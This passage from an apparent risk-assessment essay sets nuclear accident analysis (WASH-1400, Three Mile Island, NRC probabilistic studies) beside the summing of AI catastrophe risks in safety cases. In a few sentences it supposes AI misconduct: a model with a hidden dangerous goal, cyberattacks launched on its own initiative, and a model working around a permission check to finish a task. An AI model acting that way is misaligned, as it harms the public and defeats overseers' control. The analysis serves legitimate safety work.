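2. The frequency of an outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, is the sum of the frequencies of all the scenarios that lead to it.
3. For a harm that varies in size, such as the amount of radioactive material released, the overall probability distribution is the sum of the distributions for the separate scenarios, each weighted by how likely the scenario is.
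4. The mean total frequency is the sum of the mean frequencies of the scenarios. Mean consequences add up in the same way, after weighting by likelihood.

A developer might use the first two properties to arrive at the 0.08% biological risk in the example. If one capable group a year tries to build a weapon with the public model, 5% of such attempts get past the safeguards, and 1% of those lead to a catastrophe, the risk from the public model is 1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05% a year. If attacks using stolen model files add another 0.03%, the total biological risk is 0.08%.

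The fourth property is that mean frequencies add up even if the errors in different estimates are linked, for instance because two teams relied on the same flawed capability test. The mean here is the average over the range of values an analyst uses to describe an uncertain frequency. Some other summaries of an uncertain estimate don't add up this way, and adding upper estimates can give a misleading total.

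Linked errors differ from linked events, which the third assumption rules out. The IAEA recognises that this assumption can fail, for example when one storm brings both flooding and high winds. It suggests treating such a combination as a single scenario, but notes that researchers are still working out how to assess these scenarios in practice.

Constant frequency is also a doubtful assumption for AI, because attackers learn from failed attempts and share the methods that work, while developers repair weaknesses after an incident. The IAEA acknowledges a similar problem in its own field, where a major nuclear accident can change the whole industry.

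When the assumptions fail, the sum of the mean frequencies still gives the expected number of catastrophes, as long as each frequency is right on average. But the formula above may no longer convert that number correctly into the probability of at least one catastrophe.

### Expected harm

The expected harms from each hazard can also be added, whether or not the hazards are independent. The 10,000 imagined years contain 28 catastrophes. If each kills 10,000 people, they cause 280,000 deaths in total, an average of 28 per year. Those deaths occur in 28 years with 10,000 deaths each if the catastrophes never coincide, and in 9 years with an average of about 31,000 deaths each if they coincide as often as possible.

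This works because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The probability of at least one catastrophe can be lower than the sum of the separate probabilities, because a year with four catastrophes counts the same as a year with one.

More overlap between hazards therefore lowers the probability of a bad year, leaves the expected harm unchanged and makes the worst years worse. A developer that looks only at the probability of at least one catastrophe would see this overlap as an improvement, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

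The harm from two catastrophes together may differ from the sum of the harms each would do alone. If a cyberattack cuts off power during a pandemic, hospitals may lose patients who would have survived either event alone. Two teams that each estimate the harm from one hazard in an otherwise normal year would both miss those deaths. The expected harms can still be added, but only if the estimates include the extra harm from the combination and count it once.

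### What must match before adding

The formulas assume that all the figures measure the same thing. Most ways of getting a total wrong violate that assumption and have little to do with the arithmetic.

Residual risks must refer to the same harm before they can be added. The IAEA describes this problem at nuclear sites, which often have both reactors and pools for storing used fuel. Analysts frequently define reactor core damage by the temperature of the metal casing around the fuel, with a limit of 1,200°C. For a storage pool, they may instead check whether water still covers the fuel or whether somebody has damaged it while handling it. The sum of the two frequencies may mean little, so it is better to add the risks at a later stage, where both can be expressed as releases of radioactive material or health effects.

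AI developers face the same difficulty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a risk threshold can refer to a harm, such as a number of deaths, or to an event that may lead to harm, such as somebody acquiring a biological weapon. Suppose one team estimates a 0.5% yearly probability that a group acquires such a weapon with the model's help, and another estimates a 0.06% yearly probability of a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people. These figures can't be added, because only the second is a probability of deaths. If 16% of acquisitions would lead to more than 1,000 deaths, the comparable biological figure is 0.08%.

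Even with a common cut-off, a hazard's share of the total probability may not reflect its importance. *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry that draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, compares threats to humanity's future by how much each contributes to the total. It can do so because it assumes that these risks differ in probability but not in severity. That assumption is much weaker for catastrophes with a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, because one may be thousands of times worse than another.

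The figures must also use the same baseline. Some estimates describe the whole risk of an event, while others describe only the increase from releasing the model. Koessler and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Adding an increase for one hazard to the whole risk for another produces a number with no clear meaning.

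Risk estimates also need to be converted to a single unit of exposure before they are added. Estimates for an AI model might be per attack, per release or per year. Limits in other industries also use different units, as well as describing different harms. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, which is three in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

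If conditions change during the year, the analyst can weight the risk in each period by the period's length, as the IAEA does for reactors that alternate between full power and shutdown. A model might spend three months in limited release at a yearly risk of 0.1% and nine months in open release at 0.3%. Its average risk for the year would be (0.25 × 0.1%) + (0.75 × 0.3%), or 0.25%.

The figures also have to cover the same population and the same systems. If each person in a country of 60 million has a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the country can expect 60 deaths a year, which is very different from a one-in-a-million chance that anybody dies. Similarly, an estimate of biological risk from a filtered public model can't be directly combined with an estimate of loss of control from the company's internal use of a less restricted version. A total for the company would need both hazards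 assessed for both versions.

Finally, no scenario should be counted twice. Models of ordinary equipment faults at nuclear plants often include power cuts due to bad weather, and a separate model of natural hazards may include the same power cuts. To avoid this, an IAEA example uses one model for high wind without heavy rain, another for heavy rain without high wind, and a third for both together, so that each event belongs to exactly one model.

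Cyberattacks that an AI model launches on its own initiative create the same problem. Suppose they carry a yearly risk of 0.02% in the four-hazard example, and both the cyber team and the loss-of-control team have counted it. The sum should then be 0.26% rather than 0.28%, still above the tolerance. If each team had left these attacks to the other, the sum would be too low.

Removing duplicates differs from allowing for catastrophes that coincide. A duplicate is one event that appears on two lists, so it inflates every kind of total, including expected harm. If two separate catastrophes happen in the same year, the expected harm should include both.

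Accounting for every possible coincidence would require an analyst to consider many combinations. In the IAEA's example of a site with two reactors and a fuel pool, an accident can involve any one of the three, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. With *n* sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so four AI hazards have 15. The IAEA expects analysts of sites with many sources to use simpler, more cautious methods. The plain sum is one of these, since it can't understate the probability of at least one catastrophe if the inputs are right.

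### Several years of exposure

A yearly risk builds up for as long as the model remains in use. If the risk *R* stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *y* years is 1 − (1 − *R*)^*y*. With the independent total of 0.2797% per year, the probability over five years is 1 − 0.997203⁵, or about 1.39%. Multiplying the yearly risk by five gives nearly the same answer, 1.40%, because the rare event approximation works for years as well as hazards.

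| Years in use | Four-hazard example | A model exactly at the 0.2% yearly tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 1.39% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 2.76% | 1.98% |

A tolerance therefore needs a stated period. If the limit is 0.2% per year, a model can stay within it every year and still have a total risk of about 1% over five years. If the 0.2% covers the model's whole time in use, the four-hazard example would exceed it in less than nine months.

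The assumption that years are independent suits some hazards better than others. New attackers may appear every year, so the biological risk may start afresh each time. Loss of control could be different if the 0.09% mainly reflects doubt about a fixed property of the model, such as whether it has a hidden dangerous goal. In the extreme case, a model with such a goal would act on it within the first year, and a model that got through that year safely would pose no further risk of this kind. The five-year total for the example would then fall from 1.39% to about 1.03%.

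## Nuclear analysis of one initiating event at a time

Adding up risks requires a probability for every hazard, but for decades nuclear regulators licensed reactors without reliable probabilities. They required designers to show that the plant could withstand each accident on a list of possible accidents. Engineers call this deterministic analysis, and it resembles the way AI developers argue safety hazard by hazard.

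The accidents on the list are called design-basis accidents. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that designers included events they judged credible. Every plant had to cope with a loss of outside power, for example, but designers could leave out a meteor strike because it was possible but not credible. Each entry is actually an initiating event, meaning an event that could start an accident.

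### The steps of the analysis

1. The analyst chooses an initiating event, such as a pipe break.
2. The analyst assumes one further failure in the safety equipment, whichever would do the most damage.
3. The analysis counts only equipment that meets the standards for safety use. Other equipment might help in a real accident but gets no credit.
4. Where an input is uncertain, the analyst uses a pessimistic value.
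5. A computer model calculates what happens to the plant.
6. The analyst compares the result with fixed limits, called acceptance criteria. The plant has to meet all of them.

The second step is the single-failure rule. Under the US design criteria (*Appendix A to Part 50*, reproduced by CustomsMobile), several failures with one cause count as a single failure. For example, if a burst pipe floods a room and stops two pumps, the plant must manage without either pump.

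Under the criteria for electricity, an analyst may take little for granted. A plant has a supply from the grid and its own supply on site, which includes batteries. Each must be sufficient when the other is not working, and the on-site supply must also withstand a single failure.

### A break in the largest pipe

In a water-cooled reactor, water flows past fuel rods, which are uranium pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If the largest pipe breaks clean through, water pours out of both ends. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps must supply new water before the cladding gets too hot. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the metal brittle.

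Analysts can take their pessimistic assumptions from the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. They include the following:

- The reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, unless the operator can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error.
- The decay of fission products releases 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 industry standard gives.
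- The pipe breaks in whichever way makes the cladding hottest, after the analyst has tried a range of break sizes and flow rates.
- The only emergency cooling equipment still working is what remains after the most damaging single failure.

Appendix K rules out some favourable assumptions. Once part of a fuel rod gets too hot for ordinary boiling to cool it, the analyst can't assume that ordinary boiling resumes there while the reactor is still losing pressure, even if the calculated conditions would justify it.

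The calculated outcome must meet five criteria, which appear in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | No more than 17% of its thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen produced | No more than 1% of the amount if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
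| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low for as long as the fuel produces significant heat |

Suppose the worst pipe break at a hypothetical plant would heat the cladding to 2,100°F. The plant passes if it also meets the other four criteria. If the cladding would reach 2,250°F, the plant would fail, no matter how rarely such pipes break.

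According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), the temperature and oxidation limits are proxies for the aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The US nuclear industry wants to use fuel for longer, but heavily used fuel can break into fragments and escape from its cladding during a loss of coolant. Temperature and oxidation alone may therefore not show whether the core remains coolable.

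An operator can use a realistic model instead of Appendix K, but must then estimate the model's uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. That probability describes errors in the calculation, not the frequency of pipe breaks. In 2000, the NRC reported that most evaluations still used Appendix K.

Operators must also keep track of changes and errors in their models. If the resulting temperature changes add up to more than 50°F, counting increases and decreases alike, the operator has 30 days to report them. The NRC therefore adds up small errors within the analysis of one accident, but these acceptance criteria include no step for adding up the risks of different accidents.

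### Stricter limits for more frequent events

The design criteria in Appendix A distinguish events that engineers expect during a plant's life from accidents that they consider credible but do not expect:

| Group | Examples | What the plant must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences, expected at least once in the plant's life | Turbine shutdown; loss of all outside power | Fuel stays within its specified design limits |
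| Postulated accidents | Break in the largest pipe | Core stays cooled; the containment building and other vital functions remain intact |

Some damage to the fuel may be tolerable in an accident that will probably never happen, but not every time a turbine shuts down. The stricter limit for frequent events therefore reduces both the harm from each event and the total harm over the plant's life.

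Deterministic analysis uses judgements about probability to choose the events and sort them into groups. Appendix A also allows designers to leave out some effects of a pipe break, such as the whipping of a broken pipe, if they can show that a break is extremely unlikely. But once an event is in a group, its exact frequency no longer matters. An event that happens every year has to meet the same limit as one that happens once in forty years, although it gives the safety equipment forty times as many chances to fail.

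### The case for ignoring the probabilities

Early attempts to calculate accident probabilities went badly. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed examining each small fault in a chain leading to disaster and combining the results. Within eight months the company realised it couldn't get realistic figures. Bartel writes that its statisticians didn't know the reactors, its engineers didn't know the statistics, and it was hard to imagine every path to failure.

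In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor could run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before an accident. The commission recognised that the estimates were far too optimistic and the range far too wide to be useful.

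The best argument for deterministic analysis is that duplicate pumps and a generous margin make a plant safer even if no one can calculate by how much. A reviewer can also check the assumptions and repeat the calculation, and the result is a clear pass or fail. When probability estimates differed by a factor of 100 million, comparing them with an overall tolerance would have meant very little.

Pessimism can, however, make a rule unworkable. In the late 1940s a safety committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping the public out of a zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor the radius was five miles. The committee argued that it knew too little to be less cautious, but even at Hanford, a large and remote site, some of the zones extended past the site boundary.

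### What a full set of passes leaves out

A plant can pass every analysis on its list and still be vulnerable to several independent failures at once. In a station blackout, for example, a plant loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. The NRC did not issue a rule on blackouts until 1988, and the eCFR still labels coping with one a "non-design basis accident". The introduction to Appendix A also lists simultaneous, non-random failures of duplicate equipment as something its criteria do not yet fully address.

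Human error is difficult to include because operators can do more than fail to act. They can also turn off working equipment, or misunderstand the accident and make several mistakes as a result. An analysis that assumes the loss of one component doesn't cover these errors.

The analysis also leaves out events that are not on its list. US plants must withstand the worst natural events on record for their area, with a margin for limited data, but any such margin can be too small. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Emergency power worked as intended until a tsunami disabled it, and three reactor cores melted. *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class* (Siu, 2021), a set of slides by an NRC risk specialist, classes that tsunami as beyond the design basis.

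Passing several deterministic tests also sets no numerical limit on the total risk, because a cladding temperature of 2,100°F does not indicate how often the accident happens or how often more than one safeguard fails. In the four-hazard example, passing every threshold does limit the total, to 0.4%, because the per-hazard thresholds are probabilities.

### The Reactor Safety Study

By the early 1970s, members of Congress wanted a study that covered both the consequences and the probabilities of reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead it. More than 50 people worked on the study, which the NRC published as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. They tried to identify every important sequence of failures at two reactors and used fault trees to estimate the probability of each.

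Licensing had concentrated on the large pipe break. Rasmussen's team found that this accident mattered less than people had thought and that small breaks mattered much more. The team also drew attention to station blackouts and to transients, which are disturbances to normal operation such as a turbine shutdown.

A plant that can survive a large break can't be assumed to survive a small one, even though the large break looks worse. After a large break, the pressure falls quickly and automatic systems can flood the core with high-volume, low-pressure pumps. After a small break, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps, which deliver less water at higher pressure, and the operators have more to do.

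The present rule requires analysts to calculate breaks of different sizes. But passing the calculation for a small break shows only that the plant can handle that break with one further failure. An analyst also needs to know how often small breaks happen and how often several safeguards fail to estimate how much small breaks add to the total risk. If small breaks were ten times as common as large ones and the safeguards were equally likely to fail, small breaks would damage the core ten times as often.

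The study estimated that accidents were more frequent than experts had expected, but that most would be less harmful. Its executive summary compared nuclear risk favourably with other dangers, including hurricanes and air crashes. Critics thought the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. After a request from Congress, the NRC appointed a panel of seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis, which reported in September 1978.

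The panel praised the methods and agreed that transients, small breaks and human error deserved more attention from regulators. But it found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had considered only accidents at full power. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error (quoted in the University of Victoria's *Reports Summary Wash 1400*). In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures. Thomas Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff" (NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, 2011).

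### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Water escaped through the valve, with the same effect as a small pipe break. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps needed to cool the core, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

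Siu describes this accident as an anticipated transient followed by additional failures and errors. The initiating event was therefore a frequent type, subject to the strictest design criteria, yet the accident partly melted the core. A plant can meet the limits for an initiating event and still suffer a severe accident if more goes wrong than the analysis assumed.

The accident restored the study's reputation, and official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits WASH-1400 with "prophetically" identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. Bartel more carefully says that the study had correctly found that a small break could lead to core damage, and had predicted that the containment building would hold most of the radioactive material. But Bartel adds that it had not identified the actual sequence,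 in which operators turned off necessary pumps, and that the pressurised-water reactor it examined was of a different design.

The accident was also weak evidence for the study's probabilities. It happened after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found this consistent with the estimated probability of such a release, but one accident in 400 reactor-years is consistent with a wide range of frequencies. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 16,000 reactor-years to one in 72. The accident was a good reason to take small breaks and human error more seriously, but it did little to resolve the Lewis panel's criticism of the numbers.

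The NRC has since moved further towards probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the estimated frequencies of many accident scenarios, but it has kept deterministic rules. According to the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), the agency rejected a proposed deterministic approach to these accidents in 2025 because it preferred one that accounts for risk. Part 53, a new optional set of rules for reactors, departs from the single-failure rule, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*.

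In July 2026 the NRC proposed wider changes to its older licensing rules (NRC, 2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

### The parallel with an AI safety case

AI developers also draw the conclusion of each hazard's safety case without considering the other hazards, and they avoid probabilities for much the same reason early nuclear regulators did.

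But an AI capability threshold usually applies to what the model can do, such as how much it helps with a virology task, whereas the 2,200°F limit applies to the fuel's predicted condition during an accident, calculated under specified worst-case assumptions. A comparable nuclear rule would limit the reactor's power without requiring a calculation of what happens when a pipe breaks.

To calculate an outcome, an AI developer would need to work out how many attackers would try to cause a catastrophe and how far they would get with the model's help. Nuclear engineers can check their equations against experiments on escaping water and heated fuel rods. AI developers can test parts of an attack, and Anthropic does try to defeat its own cyber safeguards, but no similarly tested method connects the results to deaths or damage.

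The nuclear single-failure rule would also make some AI safety cases more demanding. Under the definition in Appendix A, the setting that turned off both Anthropic's biological weapons filters and its logging counts as a single failure. A safety case using the rule would have to show in advance that the risk was acceptable with both safeguards off.

AI developers would find fixed criteria harder to copy. Reviewers may disagree about whether a model makes catastrophe "significantly more likely", whereas engineers can agree on whether 2,100°F is below a limit of 2,200°F. A developer could write a more precise limit but would still need evidence that staying below it prevents the harm.

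Choosing a worst case is also harder for AI. No pipe break can be larger than a complete break of the largest pipe, and engineers can find that pipe on a drawing. Nobody has an equivalent limit for a cyberattack or for what a misaligned model might attempt. Human attackers look for whatever the analyst overlooked, and a capable model might do the same.

A developer that chooses its worst case well could still repeat the mistake of concentrating on the most dramatic event. Three Mile Island began with a routine fault. In a comparable AI accident, a model might work around a permission check to finish an ordinary task, monitoring might then fail, and staff might respond wrongly.

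## Nuclear assessment of all initiating events together

Deterministic analysis shows whether a plant can withstand a particular initiating event, while probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often the plant will have a severe accident from any cause.

According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, a web page on the regulator's largest recent study of this kind, a PRA addresses three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Modern assessments also address how confident the analysts are in their answers.

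### The steps of a PRA

1. The analyst lists the initiating events and estimates how often each one happens.
2. For each event, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is one accident scenario.
3. Fault trees supply the probability of failure at the branches.
4. The analyst multiplies along each path, then adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, for all the initiating events.

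The result is the core damage frequency (CDF), given here in accidents per million reactor-years because the frequencies are small. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, or one accident in 10,000 years, is 100 per million.

One small example is the loss of a plant's service water, which cools other equipment, including the seals of the large pumps that circulate water through the reactor. If the seals lose their cooling, they may leak, which has the same effect as a small pipe break, and without service water the plant may have no long-term way to cool the core. In the model that the NRC's analysts used, the seals are certain to leak unless operators stop the pumps within 13 minutes, and they may fail even if the operators do so.

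*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) gives a frequency of 34.7 per million reactor-years for this initiating event, a probability of 0.2 for seal failure, and an overall probability of 0.25 for core damage after the event. The simplified tree below uses these figures and an invented probability of 0.0625 that operators stop the pumps too late, chosen so that the tree matches the overall 0.25.

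| Operators stop the pumps in time | Seals hold | Probability of the path | Frequency per million reactor-years | Core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9375 × 0.8 = 0.75 | 26.0 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.9375 × 0.2 = 0.1875 | 6.5 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.0625 | 2.2 | Yes |

Loss of service water therefore adds 6.5 + 2.2 = 8.7 per million to the CDF. The analyst repeats the calculation for every other initiating event and adds the results.

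Suppose a fault tree shows that a plant loses emergency power if both of its diesel generators fail, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 1 in 400, or 0.0025. If a fault in a shared fuel supply could also stop both generators, the analyst adds its probability, say 0.001, for a total of 0.0035. The shared fault is much less likely than the failure of either generator, but it accounts for more than a quarter of the total.

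A minimal cut set is a combination of failures just sufficient to damage the core. Most contribute very little to the risk of core damage. Cooper and colleagues needed only 50 to account for 95% of the core damage caused by loss of service water, and 335 to do so for the mildest earthquakes.

### Fire, earthquake and wind

Analysts call accidents "internal events" if they begin with equipment faults, such as a pipe break, or human errors. Fires, earthquakes and high winds are harder to model because they can start an accident and also damage the equipment needed to stop it. The analyst divides each of these hazards into scenarios or levels of severity, estimates how often each occurs, and identifies the equipment it would disable. The analyst then uses the event and fault trees to work out what could happen without that equipment.

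For example, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023) divides earthquakes into eight bands by the strength of the shaking. An earthquake in the two strongest bands would almost certainly damage the core, but these earthquakes are very rare. They contribute only 2% of the earthquake risk, so an analysis limited to them would miss nearly all of it. The four middle bands contribute 74%.

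Moderate events also matter most for wind. About three-quarters of the wind total comes from straight-line winds and the rest from tornadoes. More than 77% of the straight-line part comes from winds below 129 miles per hour. In a typical accident of this kind, the wind cuts off outside power and the emergency generators then fail for unrelated reasons.

Human error is especially important in fires, because a fire may leave operators with few working systems. The largest single contributor is their failure to start a backup method of cooling the core, which is a factor in 24% of the fire total.

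The NRC documents these analyses in separate volumes. Unlike the AI verdicts, they all estimate the same outcome, core damage, at the same reactor and in the same unit of measurement, so analysts can add the results.

### Core damage, radioactive releases and deaths

A PRA can stop at core damage or continue to the effects on the public. Engineers distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1** estimates the frequency of core damage.
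- **Level 2** estimates how often radioactive material escapes, how much, and when.
- **Level 3** adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and economic damage.

A common Level 2 measure is the large early release frequency (LERF), which covers releases that could reach people before they have had time to leave. Its definition varies. In the NRC's study, a release counts if more than 4% of the core's iodine escapes and the public has less than three and a half hours' warning, measured from the declaration of a general emergency to the point when 1% of the iodine has escaped.

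The NRC set out two health objectives in a 1986 policy statement. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, give the usual figures for both:

- The yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within about a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. In numbers, this is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million.
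- The yearly risk of fatal cancer due to the plant, for people within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. This comes to 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000.

These objectives limit the risk to a person and set no direct limits on the reactor. Checking whether a plant meets them requires a Level 3 PRA, which few plants have, so the NRC generally uses two substitutes that are easier to calculate: a CDF of 100 per million reactor-years (10⁻⁴ per year) and a LERF of 10 per million (10⁻⁵).

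Both substitutes are objectives rather than legal limits in the United States. Swiss law limits the CDF of existing plants to 100 per million. Many countries use 10 per million for new plants, and the Netherlands has a limit of 1 per million. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

### The NRC's study of a two-reactor site

In September 2011 the NRC's commissioners directed their staff to do a Level 3 PRA of a whole site with two reactors, pools for used fuel, and dry storage. It was the agency's first new study at this level in decades. The staff completed the project in May 2026 with the draft summary report announced in the NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026).

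The figures below are for one of the two reactors while it is running. Strictly, they are per reactor-critical-year, meaning a year of operating time. An accident that damages both reactors depends on what they share, so it needs a separate calculation. Sancaktar and colleagues assessed the plant as it was in 2012, then made a simpler estimate of the effect of newer equipment:

| Hazard | CDF per million years, 2012 plant | With newer equipment | Reduction |
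|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 64.7 | 26.7 | 59% |
| Internal fires | 61.4 | 53.4 | 13% |
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21% |
| High winds | 13.8 | 4.9 | 65% |
| **Total** | **151** | **93.4** | **38%** |

In the 2012 plant, each hazard is below the guideline of 100 per million, but the total is about 50% above it. The four-hazard example has the same pattern, but these figures come from a detailed model of a real plant.

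A later paper by Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, gives a lower total CDF for a single reactor of 125 per million (1.25 × 10⁻⁴), which also exceeds the guideline. They do not break this figure down by hazard or explain why it differs from 151.

The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the NRC applies its guideline to the total, not to each hazard. A hazard-by-hazard check also misleads here only if the limit lies between the largest single hazard, 64.7 per million, and the total, 151. Every hazard in the 2012 plant would fail on its own if the limit were 10, and even the total would pass with a limit of 200.

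The table also shows the danger of leaving out hazards. An assessment of internal events and floods alone would have given 64.7 per million and seemed to leave a comfortable margin, but adding fires nearly doubles that figure.

### The effect of newer equipment

Since 2012 the plant has added better pump seals and portable backup equipment for long power cuts, part of an industry programme called FLEX. These changes reduce the total to 93.4 per million, just below the guideline. They help most in accidents that involve a loss of power or leaking seals, which are common after internal faults and high winds. They help much less in fires, so fires' share of the total rises from 41% to 57%.

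The analysts had little data on how reliably the new measures would work. They used expert judgement to set the probability that both the portable equipment and a last-resort way of running a steam-driven pump would fail. This probability was 9% for internal events, 25% for high winds, and 50% for fires and earthquakes.

These judgements affect whether the plant meets the guideline. If the new equipment brought no benefit in fires, the total would be about 101 per million, slightly above the guideline. Sancaktar and colleagues consider their assumptions for fire, wind and earthquakes more likely to be pessimistic than optimistic, so the true total may be lower. Even so, the estimated total is only 7% below the guideline, which leaves little room for error.

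### What the total leaves out

A reactor can also have an accident while it is shut down for refuelling or maintenance. In a 2025 volume of the study, the NRC estimated the CDF from internal events during shutdown at 13 per million calendar years for the 2012 plant, or 6.3 with the newer equipment.

The earlier total is per year of operating time, so it must be converted before this figure can be added. Assuming the reactor runs for 93% of the year, operation contributes 0.93 × 93.4 = 86.9 per million to the newer plant's CDF per calendar year. Adding 6.3 for shutdown gives 93.2. That leaves 6.8 per million for fires, earthquakes and winds during shutdown, which the study did not calculate.

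IAEA guidance recommends that anyone using a PRA to show that a plant meets a safety goal include all initiating events, hazards and operating modes, unless the goal itself has a narrower scope. If the PRA omits any of these, the analyst should show in some other way that the missing parts do not threaten compliance. An AI developer comparing total risk with an overall tolerance would need a similar argument for any hazard it had not estimated.

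### Different measures, different answers

The 2012 plant exceeds the guideline for core damage but meets the other three by a wide margin:

| Measure, per million years | US objective | 2012 plant | With newer equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 100 | 151 | 93 |
| Large early release | 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Prompt death of a nearby resident | 0.5 | Less than 0.000001 | Less than 0.000001 |
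| Fatal cancer within ten miles | 2 | 0.065 | 0.040 |

Only about 1% of core damage accidents lead to a large early release. In most of the others, the containment building fails later, after people have had time to leave. Authorities would also move residents away from contaminated land, which would reduce the number of cancers. The estimated cancer risk is therefore about a thirtieth of the objective. With the same mix of accidents, core damage would have to happen more than 40 times as often as the guideline allows before the cancer risk reached the objective.

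Whether the overall risk of this reactor is acceptable depends on the measure. The health objectives come closest to what the public presumably cares about most, but they cover only deaths. Cooper and colleagues estimate an average economic cost within 50 miles of $230,000 per reactor-year of operation. Releases happen about 160 times per million years in their model, so the average cost per release is roughly $1.4 billion. The core damage guideline limits these accidents even if everyone escapes in time.

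Adding up many scenarios can also produce impossible results. For earthquakes at the 2012 plant, Sancaktar and colleagues estimate 12 large releases (early or late) per million years but only 11 core damage accidents. Such releases can't be more frequent than the core damage that causes them. The excess comes from approximations in the calculation, which are inaccurate for earthquakes because many components then have a high probability of failing. Sancaktar and colleagues warn that their figures can overstate the frequency of large releases.

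### How far anyone should rely on the study

The NRC doesn't treat these totals as a final assessment of the plant's risk. In 2022 it wrote that using the study to assess that risk "is not appropriate" and that it would not base any decision about the plant on the study. In the 2023 volume it wrote only that the reports will not be the "sole basis" for such decisions. The owner supplied the information voluntarily, and the analysts changed some of it to fit the NRC's own methods and assumptions. They also simplified some parts of the analysis because they lacked time and data. The plant has changed since it was modeled.

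Anderson (2026) wrote *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US trade association. The NEI concluded from the results that operating plants have very large margins to the safety goals and that FLEX has roughly halved the CDF. It opposes any general requirement for existing plants to produce a full Level 3 PRA, or to assess risks during shutdown or accidents affecting several reactors at once. It wants the NRC to show first that the benefits would justify the cost.

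The NEI's members would have to pay for these assessments, but the concern about cost is reasonable because this study took the regulator almost 15 years. The large margins to the health objectives also suggest that a full assessment of every plant might change few decisions. But the NRC had to do the study to establish how large those margins were, and it found that the margin for core damage was small or negative.

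### Pairing the two kinds of analysis

Regulators usually want both a PRA and a deterministic analysis, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

NEI 18-04 is an industry method that combines them for advanced reactors, in particular those that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. Fleming, Wallace and Afzali (2018), in *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events*, describe the project behind it, which the US Department of Energy sponsored jointly with the industry. The NRC endorsed the method in 2020 in its Regulatory Guide 1.233. It works as follows:

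1. The designer builds a PRA and groups similar scenarios into event families.
2. The designer sorts the families by frequency, from events expected during the plant's life to those that are very unlikely.
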